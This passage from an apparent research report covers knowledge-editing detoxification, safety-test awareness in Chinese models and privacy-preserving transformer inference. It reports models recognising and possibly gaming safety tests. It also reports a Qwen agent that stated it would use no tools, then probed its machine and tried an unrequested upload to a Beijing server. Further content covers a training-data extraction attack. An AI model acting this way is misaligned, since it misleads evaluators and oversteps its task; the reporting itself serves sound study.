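*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the tendency to repeat can make an edited model seem safer than it is. The team, from Central China Normal University, tested DINM and a second editing method, FT-M, on six models. They noticed that an edited model might answer a harmful question by writing "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier passes because nonsense is harmless. They call this effect pseudo-detoxification. It also inflated ChatGLM3-6B's results in Korean.

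In the first experiment, they applied DINM to each model on 50 SafeEdit cases, with ten training steps and a fairly high learning rate (the size of each step). Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B stayed free of noticeable repetition. The team then tried five learning rates and between one and fifteen steps. Stronger edits generally removed more unsafe answers but caused more repetition, while the weakest edits left the model unsafe.

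This casts doubt on the 96.8 percent for Mistral, since the SafeEdit classifier would probably have marked repeated words as safe. It does not show how much of that figure is spurious. Wang and colleagues' measure of fluency fell only from 5.34 to 4.58 for Mistral, so their edits may have disrupted the model less than those in Dong's first experiment.

Developers would also need to fix more than one problem. Wang and colleagues tested each edit separately, whereas Dong and colleagues made ten edits in a row to the same model and checked it against all ten cases after each one. Failures (unsafe or repetitive answers) fell steadily only for Llama2-7B, as they should if the edits worked together. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became repetitive, and on Ministral-8B the edits interfered with each other and unsafe answers increased. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. The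 team tried only one random order, but a method that depends on a favorable order would be hard to use.

The team translated 100 cases from English into eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Thai. Qwen2-7B with DINM was the only combination that worked consistently when the edit and the test were in the same language. For most models, safety gained from edits in English did not carry over to the other languages, and Qwen2-7B with DINM was again the main exception. A company with users in many countries might have to repeat the edits in each language, and these would accumulate in the same model.

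### What prompt tests miss

S-Eval and SafeEdit rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use, which is becoming less safe to assume. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, had put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. The laboratory found that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising such tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

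Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80. The Next Web takes a high score to mean that the model also adjusted its answers, but Chow describes only recognition, which could lead to gaming the test. A model may notice a test without changing its behavior. Neither report names an Alibaba model among those tested.

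Prompt tests also judge what a model writes, so they can miss harm an agent does through its actions. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere described such a case in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. It had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). The upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no internet connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal rule.

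The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to Cohere's figure in AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). A service that handles ten million actions a week could still have up to 100 such attempts. A benchmark of ordinary size would probably miss the behaviour. Even if each of the 22,000 prompts in S-Eval's main test counted as one action, the expected number of attempts would be less than one. A judge that read only the model's statement about tools would also have detected nothing wrong.

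Cohere could not tell whether Qwen's attempt to send a file to Beijing was deliberate or left over from training. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that outside researchers favour the second explanation. Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. According to Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), the destination address did not exist, which makes deliberate spying less likely, although someone could have claimed the address and received the files.

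Critics objected to a follow-up test by Cohere, a competitor of Qwen, in which Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command. Le Recul reports that a related behaviour appeared in 23 to 36 percent of answers in a steered test. Those percentages do not measure how often the model acts this way unprompted. AsiaOne reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours. None of these accounts connects the model or its training to a joint center with Zhejiang University.

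## Computing on data without revealing it

Even a model that behaves perfectly has to receive a user's data before it can answer, and some data is too sensitive to send. Organisations face the same problem when they want to combine their data. Suppose a payments company and a university hospital want to know how many cancer patients fell behind on their bills in the year after diagnosis. The company has the payment records and the hospital has the diagnoses. Privacy law may forbid either of them to share its records, but they need only one number. Privacy-preserving computation is a family of methods for calculating that number while keeping each side's records hidden from the other.

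Secret sharing splits every number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives one to each party. The parties calculate on their shares and combine them only at the end. Anyone who collected all the shares could read the data, so the user has to trust the parties not to pool them.

Homomorphic encryption lets one party calculate on numbers that another party has encrypted, without the key. The result is also encrypted, so only the owner of the key can read it. The user mostly has to trust the mathematics. The scheme described below is secure if a problem called ring learning with errors is hard to solve, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Calculating this way is far slower than calculating on unencrypted numbers.

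Trusted hardware is an isolated part of a processor that decrypts data and works on it at close to normal speed, where the machine's owner can't read it. Users have to trust the chip's maker to have prevented leaks, and researchers have broken several such designs.

### Adding and multiplying with shares

Suppose the company's secret number is 7 and the hospital's is 5. They calculate modulo 256, so numbers start again from 0 after 255, like hours on a clock. The company splits 7 into 200, which it keeps, and 63, which it sends to the hospital. These add up to 263, which is 7 modulo 256. The hospital splits 5 into 100, which it sends to the company, and 161, which it keeps. The hospital learns nothing about the company's secret from the 63, because the company chose the 200 at random and any other secret could have produced the same 63.

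To add the secrets, each party adds the shares it holds, modulo 256. The company gets 200 + 100 = 300, or 44, and the hospital gets 63 + 161 = 224. These add up to 268, or 12, which is the sum of the secrets, 7 and 5. With only two secrets, the hospital can subtract its own 5 from 12 to find the company's 7. A total over thousands of patients reveals much less about any one of them.

Multiplication is harder:

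(200 + 63) · (100 + 161) = 200·100 + 63·161 + 200·161 + 63·100

The company can work out 200·100 alone (32 modulo 256), and the hospital can work out 63·161 alone (159 modulo 256). But the last two products, the cross terms, each need one number from the company and one from the hospital.

Homomorphic encryption solves this. The company encrypts 200 and 100 and sends them to the hospital, which multiplies them by 161 and 63 without being able to read them. The hospital adds the results to get an encrypted 100. It then subtracts a random number, say 90, and returns the encrypted difference. The company decrypts it to get 10, which it adds to its 32 to get 42. The hospital adds 90 to its 159 to get 249. The numbers 42 and 249 are shares of the product because they add up to 291, which is 35 modulo 256.

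Every multiplication of two shared numbers needs an exchange like this, and a language model does an enormous number of multiplications.

### How BumbleBee runs a model

Secure two-party inference applies these methods to a trained model, so that the model's owner does not see the user's input and the user does not see the model's weights. *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that might want to use another organisation's model to help with diagnosis without uploading patients' data.

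BumbleBee does this for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023) posted a first version of the paper on 30 October 2023. The figures below come from the final version, *BumbleBee* (2025), which appeared at the security conference NDSS in February 2025. Six of the nine authors list Ant Group as an affiliation, one lists Alibaba, and four list Zhejiang University's State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security, including two who list both Ant and the university.

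Kui Ren and Tao Wei, who co-direct ZAFC's data security laboratory, both co-wrote the paper. But the paper does not name that laboratory or any other joint center, and it acknowledges funding only from a national research program. It therefore counts as co-authored work, though it is about as close to center output as such work can be.

At the start, the server holds the model and the client holds a piece of text. BumbleBee turns fractions into whole numbers by multiplying them by 2¹⁸ and rounding. It calculates modulo 2⁶⁴ instead of 256. Between layers of the model, the data exists only as shares. At the end, the client learns the answer and the model's architecture, but not its weights.

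Most of the work is multiplying matrices, which means computing many sums of products. BumbleBee packs the numbers into polynomials so that one encrypted multiplication yields many of these sums. For example, 1·9 + 2·11 can be computed by writing the pair (1, 2) as 1 + 2X and the pair (9, 11), in reverse order, as 11 + 9X. Their product is 11 + 31X + 18X², and the coefficient of X is the sum, 31.

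In a typical layer, the client encrypts its share in this form and sends it to the server. The server multiplies it by the weights, subtracts a random mask and returns the result for the client to decrypt. The server can multiply its own share by the weights without encryption, because it has both. The attention step, which relates each word to the others, multiplies two matrices that are both split into shares, so the parties need one such exchange for each cross term.

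The 11 and the 18 in the example are useless, but earlier systems had to send such leftovers along with the answer. BumbleBee removes them first. The server copies the encrypted polynomial, flips the sign of every second coefficient in the copy, and adds it to the original, so that those coefficients cancel. After a few rounds with different patterns, only the useful coefficients remain, and the server can merge several nearly empty polynomials into one full one. For the product of a 128 × 768 matrix and a 768 × 768 matrix, this reduced traffic from 30.2 to 5.0 megabytes and took about half a second. An older packing method sent the same amount of data but took 7 seconds.

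### Replacing the curves

Transformers also pass numbers through curves such as GELU, which is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. Curves are awkward to compute on shares, so BumbleBee replaces GELU with four simpler pieces:

| Input x | Replacement for GELU(x) |
|---|---|
| below −5 | almost 0 |
| −5 to −1.97 | a polynomial of degree 3 |
| −1.97 to 3 | a polynomial of degree 6 |
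| above 3 | almost x |

Between −5 and 3, the replacement is off by at most about 0.015. Neither party must learn which piece applies, since that would reveal something about x. So they compute both polynomials, secretly compare x with the three breakpoints, and use the hidden results to select the right piece.

Lu and colleagues chose polynomials that nearly agree around −1.97. The comparison can then leave out the last few digits of x, because using the wrong polynomial near that point barely changes the result. Batching the three comparisons cut the computing time by another 35 percent. For about a million inputs, BumbleBee took 4 seconds and 0.40 gigabytes of traffic, while BOLT, a competing system from 2024, took 33 seconds and 3.85 gigabytes.

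Softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, needs the exponential function. BumbleBee first subtracts the largest score from all of them, so every input is zero or negative, and then uses

exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/64)⁶⁴,

treating anything below −14 as 0. For x = −1 this gives 0.365, and the true value is 0.368. The 64th power takes only six squarings, and squaring is cheap on shares because it has one distinct cross term instead of two.

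Lu and colleagues attribute softmax's reputation as the main bottleneck in private inference mostly to the order of operations in common code. A standard program divides every entry in a row by the row's total. Computing the total's reciprocal once and multiplying each entry by it gives the same answer with far fewer divisions.

### Time, traffic and accuracy

The team ran BumbleBee on two Alibaba Cloud machines, each with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. BERT, an early language model from Google, classifies text. For GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, which generate text, the table shows the resources needed to produce a single token, which is a word or part of one.

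| Model and input | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 400 megabits per second | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | 2.55 min | 4.86 min | 6.40 GB |
| BERT-large, 128 tokens | 6.19 min | 9.81 min | 16.37 GB |
| GPT2-base, 64 tokens | 1.48 min | 2.05 min | 2.77 GB |
| LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | 7.96 min | not given | 6.27 GB |

On the same machines, BOLT took 8.89 minutes and transferred 59.61 gigabytes for BERT-base. BumbleBee was more than three times as fast, with about a ninth of the traffic. PUMA, which divides the work among three parties, was slightly faster than BumbleBee at 2.19 minutes, but its users have to find a third party that will not collude with either of the other two.

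Accuracy fell little or not at all. With BERT-base, it stayed at 70.0 percent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and fell from 90.3 to 90.2 percent on a question-answering test. An image model's accuracy fell from 73.2 to 72.6 percent. These tests used the real protocol rather than a simulation, but they covered classification, not text generation, where small errors could build up from one token to the next.

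BumbleBee was still far from practical for a chatbot. If every token took as much time and data as the first, a 100-token reply from LLaMA-7B would take more than 13 hours and 600 gigabytes of traffic. The client also needs a powerful machine, which a hospital might have but a phone user does not. Classifying a few sensitive documents overnight would have been a more realistic use.

*CipherGPT* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a closely related system for GPT models. Five of its seven authors, including Kui Ren, also worked on BumbleBee. It multiplies matrices with a different cryptographic method, which according to Lu and colleagues saves traffic only for matrices with around ten million rows. That limits the method to models that generate text token by token, since their many small products can be combined into one large one. Lu and colleagues cite 14 gigabytes of traffic for CipherGPT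 on GPT2-base with 256 input tokens. BumbleBee used 6.61 gigabytes with 128 tokens, about the same per token.

### If one side cheats

BumbleBee's guarantees hold only if both parties follow the protocol and send no false data, though they may study everything they receive. Cryptographers call such parties semi-honest. Most research on two-party inference, including Nimbus and *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025), makes the same assumption.

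If the assumption fails, the answer can be wrong without anyone noticing. In the example above, if the hospital multiplied the encrypted 200 by 160 instead of 161, the final product would be 91 instead of 35, and the company would have no way to tell.

A dishonest party can also break privacy. In some uses the server also receives the result, so a dishonest server could swap in a model that copies the client's text to the output. A dishonest client could alter its shares between layers and use the answers to work out the weights. The assumption that both sides follow the protocol may be reasonable for a hospital and a company with a contract and a reputation to protect, but it is much weaker for a public service with anonymous users.

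Defences against cheating exist but add work. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for large transformers that is meant to stay secure when a party breaks the rules, but it needs three parties.

### Faster systems since 2023

Nimbus gives the fairest comparison with BumbleBee, because its team built both systems on the same software and ran them on the same machines. The team came from Ant Group, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, but not Zhejiang University. It included Wen-jie Lu, BumbleBee's first author, so BumbleBee was probably tested fairly. Nimbus processed one of BERT-base's twelve blocks 2.7 to 4.7 times as fast as BumbleBee, depending on network conditions.

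Part of the gain comes from having the client do the encrypted computation instead of the server. The server encrypts its weights once and sends them to the client, which stores them on disk and multiplies them by its own share whenever it has a query. The client then doesn't have to send encrypted input for each matrix product. This helps if the client asks many questions, but for a single question, having to send all the weights would reduce the gain.

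The rest comes from simpler curves. Li, Yang and colleagues found that in practice the inputs to GELU cluster around −3, with fewer than one in ten above zero, so they could use a degree-2 polynomial on a narrow middle range and straight lines elsewhere. In each block, traffic fell from 185 to 53 megabytes for GELU and from 354 to 115 megabytes for softmax.

The simpler curves reduce accuracy slightly. Across eight language tasks, BERT-base averaged 83.12 without encryption, 83.11 with BumbleBee and 82.53 with Nimbus. A little fine-tuning raised Nimbus's average to 83.04, but the model's owner has to do this training, which BumbleBee does not require.

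*Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) describes BLB, which merges neighbouring steps so that the parties switch less often between encryption and shares. On BERT and GPT-2, BLB sent half as much data as BumbleBee and ran 1.8 times as fast, but it used graphics processors, so some of the speedup may come from the hardware.

*SecDTD* (2026) saves time by dropping tokens during the computation, and *Felid* (2026) fine-tunes a model on encrypted data instead of just running one. Both cite BumbleBee, and *EncFormer* (2026), another system for private inference, cites CipherGPT. The Hangzhou work has thus become a standard reference point, but its speeds are out of date.

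### What has reached use

This research reaches working software most clearly through SecretFlow, Ant's open-source framework for privacy-preserving computation. SecretFlow supports secret sharing, homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware. It also supports federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a result reveals about any one person.

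Lu and colleagues built BumbleBee as an extension of SPU, the part of SecretFlow that runs machine learning programs on hidden data, and Ant published the code. Nimbus builds on that code. The university's contribution to SecretFlow is therefore well documented in this one case. SecretFlow's description does not mention a university, and the published code is not evidence that a hospital or bank has used BumbleBee on real data.

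The evidence that Alibaba's DataTrust uses Qin Zhan's results is thinner. In its 2025 staff profile, the university says that DataTrust and several other products protect hundreds of millions of users. It does not give a figure for each product, identify the methods used in DataTrust or report any test of them.

According to the same profile, Zhang Bingsheng works on secure computation and has long-running collaborations with Alibaba and Ant. He is secretary of an international working group on standards for secure multi-party computation. He also leads work on an ISO privacy guideline based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

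Ant's Morse group and the university's Computer Architecture Lab also formed a joint team for the Large Language Model Privacy Challenge at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference. The contest covered extracting training data from finished models and preventing such leaks. The only detailed account is Ant's own, AntTech's *Ant Group’s Morse & ARCLab Wins Both Attack and Defense Tracks*. The title overstates the result, since the team won only the attack track. In the defence track, it received an award for the best practical defence.

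In the attack, the team prompted Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for private training data and kept the candidate answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, succeeding in 23.3 percent of cases. For the defence, the team removed sensitive details from the training data and mixed in synthetic text, which reduced the success rate of the organisers' attack by 30.6 percent. AntTech reports that the model maintained its scores on two general benchmarks, but gives neither those scores nor the success rate of the organisers' attack before the defence. If that attack had originally succeeded half the time, a relative cut of 30.6 percent would still leave it succeeding in about a third of cases.

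According to AntTech, a bank already uses the technology, together with trusted hardware, to find farmers who qualify for loans. The company says lending became more efficient and customers more satisfied, but publishes no figures for either.
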